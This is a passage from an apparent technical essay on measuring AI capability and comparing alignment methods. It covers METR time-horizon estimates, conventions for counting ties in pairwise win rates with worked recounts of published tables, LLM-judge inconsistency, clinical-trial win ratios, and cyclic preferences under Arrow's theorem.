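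Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on 228 tasks and 26 models. The shared slope beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Two new methods they proposed did better still. These allow difficulty to rise unevenly with human time but describe each AI model with a single number, its ability, so their curves can't cross either. The models might still differ in slope, since the results suggest only that there are too few tasks to estimate each slope well enough to improve predictions.

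METR's note also shows that fitting a separate slope for each model can give misleading results. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. Across recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Because the 50% horizon can fall when performance improves, it is a poor basis for choosing between two close competitors.

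Much of what looks like unreliability in a model is a fixed division between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. When GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at one task were all successes or all failures, whereas the shared-slope fit would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

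Censoring also affects the human data. METR bases most task lengths only on people who succeeded. But someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would have taken them longer than that, unless they stopped for an unrelated reason. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any one model's horizon.

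By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were too short. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), argues that the abilities models need for AI research and development are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that the models did worse where success takes judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on checkable software tasks is thus weak evidence that a model will be reliable in long conversations or open-ended work.

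### Does the risk stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler reading of METR's data that does treat them as survival data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a task would take a person. Success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

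probability of success = 0.5^(t / h).

If this were right, one number would describe each agent completely. Each agent's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, so the ranking of agents would be the same at every success rate.

The data don't fit that well. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant hazard predicts about three times. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve, the Weibull:

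probability of success = 0.5^((t / h)^k).

With k = 1 this is the constant hazard, and with k below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the difference is large:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 45 minutes |
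| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

People had a k of about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly still. If a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives the agent an 86% chance of success on five-minute tasks and the person 76%. On eight-hour tasks the agent's chance is 9% and the person's is 22%, so neither is more reliable in general.

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, since that would explain why it did so well at 50% and only moderately at 80%. But its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. Ord was puzzled and suspects noise, which is consistent with the evidence for a shared slope.

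The curves disagree most at high reliability. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord leans towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method. Developers who need an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 therefore have no horizon they can use to compare agents.

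A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes more dependable as it works, or only that the data mix easy and hard tasks. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and such a mixture would make the fitted hazard fall even if each task carried a constant risk of failure. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to record the step at which each attempt went wrong.

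## How ties are counted

The win-rate formula used so far counts a tie as half a win, but alignment researchers also use other conventions. In the ten-prompt example, treating one-point gaps as ties turned a ranking into a cycle. Even when researchers agree on which comparisons are ties, the ranking can depend on how they count those ties.

### Four rules

Suppose a method wins W comparisons against a baseline, loses L and ties T, with N = W + L + T. Four rules give these results for two hypothetical methods, D and E, on 100 prompts each:

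| Rule | Formula | D: 30 wins, 10 losses, 60 ties | E: 62 wins, 28 losses, 10 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | W / (W + L) | 75% | 69% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (W + T/2) / N | 60% | 67% |
| Count a tie as not winning | W / N | 30% | 62% |
| Count a tie as a win | (W + T) / N | 90% | 72% |

D leads under the first and last rules, and E leads under the other two.

Researchers use all four. Chatbot Arena's ranking has treated a tie as half a win and half a loss, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. The win-tie rate described earlier counts a tie as a full success. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. This rule had little effect because only 4 of 168 pairs tied on one of its benchmarks and 6 of 189 on the other. It would have had more effect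 on a task the comparison left out, where five entries had perfect scores. Each of the five would have earned no wins against the other four, the same as if it had lost to them.

In a contest between only two methods, dropping and halving always agree on the leader. The halved rate is above ½ when W + T/2 is more than half of W + L + T, which simplifies to W > L. The rate without ties is above ½ under the same condition. The two are related by

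halved rate − ½ = (share of comparisons that aren't ties) × (rate without ties − ½).

Only 40% of D's comparisons were decisive, so counting each tie as half a win shrinks its lead over the baseline from 25 points to 10. E's lead shrinks only from 19 points to 17.

This shrinking can change the ranking of methods compared against the same baseline on the same number of prompts. Dropping ties ranks them by the ratio of wins to losses, which puts D (3.0) ahead of E (2.2). Counting each tie as half a win ranks them by wins minus losses, which puts E (34) ahead of D (20).

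If a tie counts as not winning, a score of 50% no longer means that two methods are evenly matched. D scores 30% under that rule, although it beat the baseline three times as often as it lost.

### Modelling ties

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Both keep a strength λ for each method and add a tie parameter ν. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

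probability that A beats B = λ_A / (λ_A + ν λ_B),

probability of a tie = (ν² − 1) λ_A λ_B / ((λ_A + ν λ_B)(ν λ_A + λ_B)).

In this model, a judge sees the gap between the two scores with some random error and calls a tie if the gap looks smaller than ln ν. With ν = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally strong methods tie with probability (ν − 1) / (ν + 1), so they tie a third of the time when ν = 2.

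Davidson's version, from 1970, is

probability that A beats B = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B)),

probability of a tie = ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B)).

Here ν is the probability of a tie between two equally strong methods, divided by the probability that A wins. When ν = 1, a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely for two such methods. For any ν, the odds of A winning rather than losing are λ_A to λ_B.

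With one ν for all pairings, Davidson's model tends to rank methods as halving ties does, rather than as dropping them does. The formula for a tie contains √λ_A where the formula for a win contains λ_A, so a tie counts half as much as a win in the fit. At the best fit, each method's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties equal its actual wins plus half its actual ties. Therefore, if every method faces only the baseline, on equally many prompts, the method with the higher halved rate gets the higher strength. A joint fit to D and E gives D about 1.9 times the baseline's strength and E about 3.1 times. But it predicts 36 ties for D and 34 for E, when they actually had 60 and 10.

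If each pairing has its own ν, the model fits both records exactly. D's strength becomes 30/10 = 3.0 and E's 62/28 = 2.2, so D leads, as it does when ties are excluded. A researcher who models ties therefore still chooses between the two rankings when deciding whether ν may differ between pairings.

Ameli and colleagues found that letting ν, the parameter that controls how likely ties are, differ between pairs of chatbots improved the fit, up to a point. They fitted 30 models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single ν, the Rao–Kupper model's typical error in the number of ties between two chatbots was about 104 on the data it was fitted to and 67 on a held-out tenth of the votes. A version that builds ν from ten numbers per chatbot cut these errors to 23 and 32. With twenty numbers per chatbot, the error on the held-out votes rose to 66,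 which suggests overfitting.

Ameli and colleagues compared chatbot rankings from 12 models and found that the top chatbots' ranks were stable, while lower ranks moved more. Chatbots in the Arena face many different opponents, so differences in tie rates probably average out to some extent, but they can't in an alignment table with one baseline.

Both approaches remain in use. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits both Davidson's model and a Bradley–Terry model that counts a tie as half a win for each side to the same data. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for proposing hypotheses, combines Davidson's model with graded verdicts, in which a slight win is worth 0.75.

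### Recounting a 2026 alignment table

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) drops ties from its win rates but publishes the counts, so readers can apply the other rules. Its method, PARED, trains a simple classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own, then rewards the model for answers that the classifier classifies as expert. The paper compares PARED with plain fine-tuning on the expert answers, with DPO, and with "direct reward" training, which aims for high helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model. PARED, DPO and direct reward training start either from the original model or from the fine-tuned one.

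Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 800 comparisons between each method and the original model. It saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

| Model and method | Wins / losses / ties | Ties dropped | Ties halved | Ties not wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | | |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 599 / 99 / 102 | 85.8% | 81.3% | 74.9% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 556 / 122 / 122 | 82.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
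| Fine-tuning alone | 522 / 139 / 139 | 79.0% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| Direct reward after fine-tuning | 494 / 175 / 131 | 73.8% | 69.9% | 61.8% |
| Direct reward | 404 / 154 / 242 | 72.4% | 65.6% | 50.5% |
| PARED | 439 / 170 / 191 | 72.1% | 66.8% | 54.9% |
| DPO | 214 / 242 / 344 | 46.9% | 48.3% | 26.8% |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | | | | |
| Direct reward after fine-tuning | 396 / 126 / 278 | 75.9% | 66.9% | 49.5% |
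| Direct reward | 236 / 109 / 455 | 68.4% | 57.9% | 29.5% |
| PARED after fine-tuning | 352 / 218 / 230 | 61.8% | 58.4% | 44.0% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 278 / 235 / 287 | 54.2% | 52.7% | 34.8% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 264 / 263 / 273 | 50.1% | 50.1% | 33.0% |
| DPO | 138 / 155 / 507 | 47.1% | 48.9% | 17.3% |

Counting each tie as half a win swaps two adjacent methods in each model's ranking, but the best and worst methods stay the same. On Qwen, PARED then ranks above direct reward training when both start from the original model, but the difference between them is within the noise whichever way ties are counted.

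On Gemma, two methods swap places depending on how ties are counted. When ties are dropped, direct reward training from the original model leads PARED after fine-tuning by 6.6 points, about twice the standard error if the two results are independent. When ties count as half a win, it trails by 0.4 points, which is practically level. When ties count as not winning, it trails by 14.5 points, about six standard errors, and falls from second of the six methods to fifth. PARED won 116 more comparisons than direct reward training but also lost 109 more, so the order depends on how many extra wins make up for an extra loss under each rule.

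If ties counted as wins, DPO from the original Gemma model would rise from last to third because 507 of its 800 comparisons were ties, even though it lost more comparisons than it won. Perhaps it tied so often because the training had barely changed the model's answers.

The ranking also reverses in a separate test on Qwen, where Wiliński and colleagues hid answer length from PARED's classifier. One version started from the original model and kept updating the classifier during training, while another started from the fine-tuned model and left the classifier fixed. With ties dropped, the first version is slightly ahead, by 84.6% to 83.7%. With each tie counted as half a win, the second leads by 79.3% to 75.3%, a gap more than twice its standard error. The first version tied 215 times and the second only 105, so dropping ties hid a difference that was probably real.

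### Equal models or easy questions

Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie is usually better evidence about the question than about the models' relative quality. They used three datasets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots, covering text chat (106,000 votes), search (24,000) and images (30,000). Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each dataset were ties.

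They tested four rating systems that update after every vote. In Elo, the system used in chess,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result),

where K is a constant and the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. It gains 0.24 × K by winning but loses 0.26 × K by drawing, so frequent draws pull the ratings together.

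Tang and colleagues skipped rating updates after draws, then used the ratings to predict each next vote, including draws. Accuracy rose in nearly every combination of dataset and rating system. The median relative gain was 1.2%, or roughly half a percentage point. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data. Though small, the gain suggests that draws are not good evidence of equal strength.

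GPT-4.1 also rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries as on the rest, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Two competent models will both answer a simple factual question correctly, so a draw on such a question can't show which is stronger.

By contrast, how often two models drew depended little on the gap between their ratings. Draws were less common only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, where they were still 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely as elsewhere. This is not strong evidence against the tie models, because Davidson's model also predicts a nearly flat pattern unless many of the models were much more than 200 points apart. If equally strong models draw 37.5% of the time, it predicts 36.5% for models 100 points apart and 33.9% for models 200 points apart. Because these rates differ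 so little, a single draw is weak evidence that two models are close in strength, even if Davidson's model is right.

Dropping ties seems better for finding out which model is stronger, because ties on easy questions don't help distinguish the models. For someone deciding whether to switch models, counting each tie as half a win seems more useful. If most real queries are easy, the new model will usually make no difference, and dropping ties hides this.

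### Ties that come from the judge

A tie can also result from how researchers instruct the judge, though both readings assume it reflects something about the answers or the question. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. Under the default instructions, the judge writes its own answer and explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 18.5% of prompts ended in a tie. Ties rose to 43.5% when Yorke asked for only the verdict, which also meant removing instructions such as the one to check for errors. Also telling the judge to put accuracy first raised them to 52.7%.

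Switching to verdicts alone turned 31.4% of prompts into ties, even though the answers were no more alike than before. Only 4.0% of prompts changed winners. The switch also lowered the candidate model's score from 53.5 to 49.4 out of 100, which moved it from slightly ahead of the baseline to slightly behind.

When each tie counts as half a win, more ties shrink a method's lead even if the decisive verdicts stay the same. A method that wins 60% of decisive comparisons has a win rate of 58.2% when 18.5% of comparisons are ties, and 55.7% when 43.5% are. Win rates calculated this way are therefore hard to compare between two papers that gave their judges different instructions.

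Few of the ties seem to result from the answers themselves. Across 17 runs under eight sets of instructions, only six of 496 prompts were tied every time. When Yorke repeated the default set-up, 43% of the previously tied prompts got a winner. But some of the wins were no more trustworthy than the ties. On three prompts, both models' answers passed the correctness checks, yet each answer won under some instructions and lost under others. Yorke chose two closely matched models, so verdicts would probably be more stable for a less even pair.

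Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) compared judges with human annotators in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* to find out which ties were correct. Judges tend to favour answers with citations, so the researchers gave them increasingly firm instructions to ignore citations. A tie is the right verdict when two answers differ only in citation-style formatting, but without such instructions GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time on one set of questions. Ties also seemed reasonable when one answer was only slightly more specific, since the annotators mostly called those pairs ties too.

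In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct but one left out part of the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 28.5% of these comparisons ties. Under the strictest instructions, which were a stress test, GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer only 2% of the time. When a separate step removed the citation formatting but kept a record of the evidence, every judge picked the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time. That step may have done part of the judging, since it noted missing support. Even so, the judges could detect differences between answers they had called tied.

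Judges often give tied scores when they score answers one at a time, and these ties can hide differences in the same way. On the 7,000 pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), comparing the answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the judge's effective accuracy at choosing the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%.

Ties do less harm to a ranking when they fall at random. Levtsov and Ustalov turned a growing share of comparisons among five text-generation systems into ties. When half the outcomes were ties, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the one from average scores, which for five systems means one or two swaps between neighbours. If each tie counts as half a win, random ties pull every win rate towards 50% in the same proportion, so they should mostly preserve the order. In the PARED table, the share of ties ranges from 13%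 to 63% depending on the method, so the rule for counting ties matters more.

### Equally safe answers

Ties are especially common in safety tests, where both methods may give a safe answer to most prompts. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, avoided the problem by changing the statistic. They compared RLHF with RLAIF, a variant that uses a language model's preferences instead of people's. For summaries and helpful dialogue, people ranked the answers without ties and the researchers computed win rates. For harmlessness, many answers were equally safe and hard to rank, so people marked each one as harmless or harmful. The share of harmless answers was 88% for RLAIF, 76% for RLHF and 64% for the fine-tuned model that both started from.

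A halved win rate would have given the same order. If a harmless answer beats a harmful one and all other pairs tie, wins minus losses must equal the difference between the two harmless rates, so

halved win rate = ½ + (difference in harmless rates) / 2.

For RLAIF against RLHF, that is 56%.

The win rate without ties also depends on whether the two methods fail on the same prompts. If RLHF also failed on every prompt where RLAIF failed, RLAIF would win 12% of comparisons and lose none, for a rate of 100%. If the two never failed on the same prompt, RLAIF would win 24% and lose 12%, for a rate of 67%. The number of harmful answers is the same in both cases, so a researcher who cares about that number should use the harmless rate or count each tie as half a win.

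### Win ratio and win odds in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have a similar dispute about the size of treatment effects. In some heart trials, they compare every treated patient with every patient in the control group, starting with the most serious outcome. The patient who lived longer wins. If neither died, they compare less serious events, such as heart attacks or hospital stays, and if nothing separates the two patients, the pair is a tie. They then compute

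win ratio = W / L,

win odds = (W + T/2) / (L + T/2).

These are the win rates with ties dropped and ties halved, written as odds.

The win ratio and win odds can give very different impressions of the same data. In *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials*, Rylance, Wagner and colleagues (2026) re-analysed five trials, including one of flu vaccination after a heart attack. In that trial, 88% of pairs were ties, and the win ratio was 1.40 while the win odds were only 1.04. These correspond to win rates of 58% and 51%. The evidence that the vaccine helped was about equally strong by either measure (p = 0.04 for both).

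Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, prefer win odds in most cases because ignoring ties exaggerates the benefit. A trial of a heart-valve repair device had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. Its win ratio was 1.48, but counting half the ties as wins and half as losses gives win odds of 1.28. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, find that win odds offer little insight. They recommend reporting the win ratio together with the win difference, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In a trial of valve replacement with few ties, the win ratio was 1.87 and the win difference 26.8 points. For the flu vaccine, the win difference would be only about two points.

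The win difference is twice the halved rate's distance from 50%, so both sides want readers to see the effect of ties and disagree mainly about how to present it. The case for keeping ties is stronger in these trials than in many alignment tests, because a tie in a trial usually means that both patients avoided every event on the list. When a language model judges two answers, a tie may mean only that its choice changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

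In a trial with one treatment and one control group, the same group does better under either rule, so the choice of rule affects only how large the benefit looks. In an alignment table that compares several methods with one baseline, methods rank by the size of their lead, so the choice can also change which method comes first.

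## Cyclic preferences and the limits of a single ranking

Even when researchers agree on how to count ties, paired comparisons can form a cycle instead of a ranking. This happened in the ten-prompt example when one-point gaps counted as ties. Preferences that fit no single order are called nontransitive, and a tie rule is only one possible cause.

### Where cycles come from

Cyclic preferences can come from an inconsistent judge. The judge might prefer answer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. Any ranking of the three then contradicts at least one of these preferences.

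Voting can produce a cycle even if every voter is consistent, as Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three voters rank the options x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that something similar happens inside a single language model. If the model follows different consistent orderings at different times, its pooled answers can form a cycle.

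Prompts can also take the place of voters. Suppose a judge scores three methods on equal numbers of three kinds of prompt:

| Method | Mathematics | Poetry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Method A beats method B on mathematics and medicine, B beats C on mathematics and poetry, and C beats A on poetry and medicine, each with an overall win rate of 67%. The judge made no mistakes, so a better judge wouldn't remove the cycle, and neither would more prompts in the same proportions. The three methods have the same mean, median and worst score.

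### Win rates that don't fit one scale

Most inconsistencies are milder than a cycle. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter, since the other two win rates determine A's win rate over C.

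A ranking can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. If method A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% and A beats C 60%, the direct comparisons give the order A, B, C. But with C as the baseline, B ranks above A, because B scores 65% and A scores 60%. This can't happen if strong transitivity holds for every trio of methods, because the winner of a direct comparison then does at least as well as the loser against every baseline. If a trio violates strong transitivity, using at least one of its members as the baseline reverses the order of the other two, barring exact draws.

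Strong transitivity can fail often even where cycles are rare. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared 80 responses in every possible pair, and 639 of the 82,160 trios, or 0.8%, formed a cycle. Among 11,841 ordered trios, weak transitivity held in 98.4% but strong transitivity in 80.2%. So the choice of baseline could matter in about a fifth of those ordered trios.

Researchers can count cycles without checking every trio. If n methods all meet and there are no ties, each trio without a cycle has exactly one member that beats the other two. A method with s wins is that member in s(s − 1)/2 trios, so

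number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over methods of s(s − 1)/2.

For comparison, a judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in about a quarter of trios.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use this count in *Can LLMs Rank?* but warn that a ranking with few cycles can still be unstable. A judge who picked a random order at the start of each run and stuck to it would never produce a cycle, but the ranking would change from run to run. When they had three language models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, the Llama model was always the most consistent within a run, while the Qwen model's rankings agreed best between runs.

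### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined how nontransitivity affects AlpacaEval, a benchmark that alignment researchers use. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 models' answers to its 805 prompts. Each judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities of preferring one answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

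They chose four trios of models with different gaps in ability. The table gives the share of prompts on which the verdicts were nontransitive, with and without the tie band:

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (two large gaps) | 4.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (large, small) | 6.0% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
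| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (small, large) | 4.0% | 22.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (two small gaps) | 8.5% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the nontransitivity comes from the tie band. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, both pairs may count as ties while A still beats C. Xu and colleagues count this as nontransitive, although the ranking A, B, C fits these results well. Without the band, the nontransitivity rate is below 3% for both judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many ties because the order in which the answers appeared affected at least one of its preferences on over 96% of prompts, and averaging over the two orders often gave a preference near 50%.

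With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, nontransitive preferences were most common among similar models. For the three most similar models, the order of the answers never changed the judge's preferences on 217 prompts. Only one of those prompts produced nontransitive preferences, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria also contribute to nontransitivity. One prompt is weak evidence for that, though the number rose to 10 of 181 when they asked the judge to reason through a checklist and allowed ties.

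Averaging over all the prompts produced no cycle among whole models. A cycle appeared when each pair of answers was judged only once, in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Showing every pair in both orders is therefore an easy way to avoid some cycles.

The rankings still changed with the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% against each other, so under Bradley–Terry they should do equally well against any other model. But GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave 61% of models the same position. Matching exact positions is a strict test, because a model that rises from tenth to fifth moves five others down. Some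 of the changes between close models may also be due to chance.

Their remedy is a round-robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. They compared the result with Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking, using Kendall's correlation:

correlation = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order.

The round-robin ranking improved the correlation by only a few pairs of models, with or without length control. With length-controlled win rates, the correlation rose from 82.1% for the standard AlpacaEval ranking to 86.3% for the round-robin, and the number of pairs in the opposite order fell from 17 to 13 of the 190 pairs that twenty models form. Without length control, the correlation rose from 63.2% to 68.4%, and the number of such pairs fell from 35 to 30.

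Because a full round-robin requires many comparisons, Xu and colleagues also tested a tournament that compares a new model with only about log₂ M of the M models already ranked, mostly those closest to it in estimated strength. Its rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the full round-robin's did.

### Judges of 2025 and 2026

In more recent measurements, too, ties and answer order cause much of the inconsistency. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) tested sets of four or five answers and counted a set as nontransitive if any trio in it was. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of the sets of four and 24.3% of the sets of five were nontransitive. These rates aren't comparable with those for single trios, since a set of five contains ten trios.

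Most of the violations involved ties, because the standard procedure records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues added up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and took the outcome with the largest total. That cut GPT-4o's rates to 2.8% and 6.0% and raised its share of correct verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5%, so in many of the ties one answer was in fact better.

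Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gave 30 verdicts per question. The researchers counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 1.1 changes per question and GPT-5-Chat's needed 2.2. When all six answers came from one model, the figures rose to 4.1 and 6.7.

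Cycles account for few of these changes. If a judge's verdicts on a pair conflict when the order is reversed, at least one of the two verdicts has to change. Such pairs account for at least 3.75 of Gemini's 4.1 changes and 6.5 of GPT-5-Chat's 6.7. Human verdicts needed 6.5 changes on the harder questions, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure includes disagreement between them. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, the number of changes fell by 11%, which suggests that judges otherwise vary their criteria from pair to pair.

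Newer judges aren't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Even when few trios of systems form cycles, many prompts can have at least one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models judge eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed cycles, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one. Eight systems form 56 trios, so even if each trio independently had a 0.8% chance of forming a cycle, about 36% of documents would have one. Gupta and Kumar also removed all the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Compared with using plain win rates, this made the ranking agree with the human ranking on one more pair of systems for one judge and one fewer for another, and made no difference for the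 other two.

These studies suggest that nontransitive verdicts are common on single prompts but seldom remain after averaging across prompts. Comparisons between alignment methods applied to the same base model may be more prone to nontransitivity, because the resulting models often give similar answers.

### Adding a method, or a copy of one

A round-robin removes the dependence on one baseline, but the ranking then depends on which methods are included. In a round-robin, Bradley–Terry ranks methods by average win rate, and adding a method changes each method's average by a different amount.

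Even adding copies can reverse a ranking. In the cyclic version of the ten-prompt example, B beats A with a win rate of 60%, C beats B with 70% and A beats C with 60%. Suppose a researcher adds exact copies of A, which tie with A and do equally well against the others. The average win rates become:

| Methods compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| One copy of A added | 50% | 50% | 50% |
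| Two copies of A added | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

C leads at first, but including two copies of A moves C to last place and B to first, even though none of the three methods has changed. B rises because it beats A, and C falls because it loses to A.

Adding a copy of a method can also change the order when there is no cycle. Under the original rule, without ties, B and C both average 40%. Adding a copy of A puts C ahead, 40% to 33%, while adding a copy of C instead puts B ahead, 47% to 43%. Alignment papers often include several variants of a new method, which may act as near copies. Mean scores and win rates against a fixed baseline don't change when a paper adds other methods to the comparison.

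Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such reversals in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records the accuracy, speed and answer length of language models on 57 academic subjects. They ranked 15 models on world history by averaging each model's rank on the three measures, which gives the same order as averaging win rates. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 then came fourth and Claude fifth. Adding one model caused a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects.

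### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, explains why it is hard to avoid both cycles and this kind of instability. It concerns rules that combine several rankings into one. The rankings can come from people, measures or prompts, here all called voters. With at least three methods and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

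- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its result is always a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- No single voter always determines the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.

Deciding each pair by majority vote can fail to give a consistent ranking. In logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Average win rates always give a ranking but fail the last condition, that the order of A and B should depend only on how the voters rank those two. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline fails it too, because the order of A and B then depends on how the voters rank each of them against the baseline.

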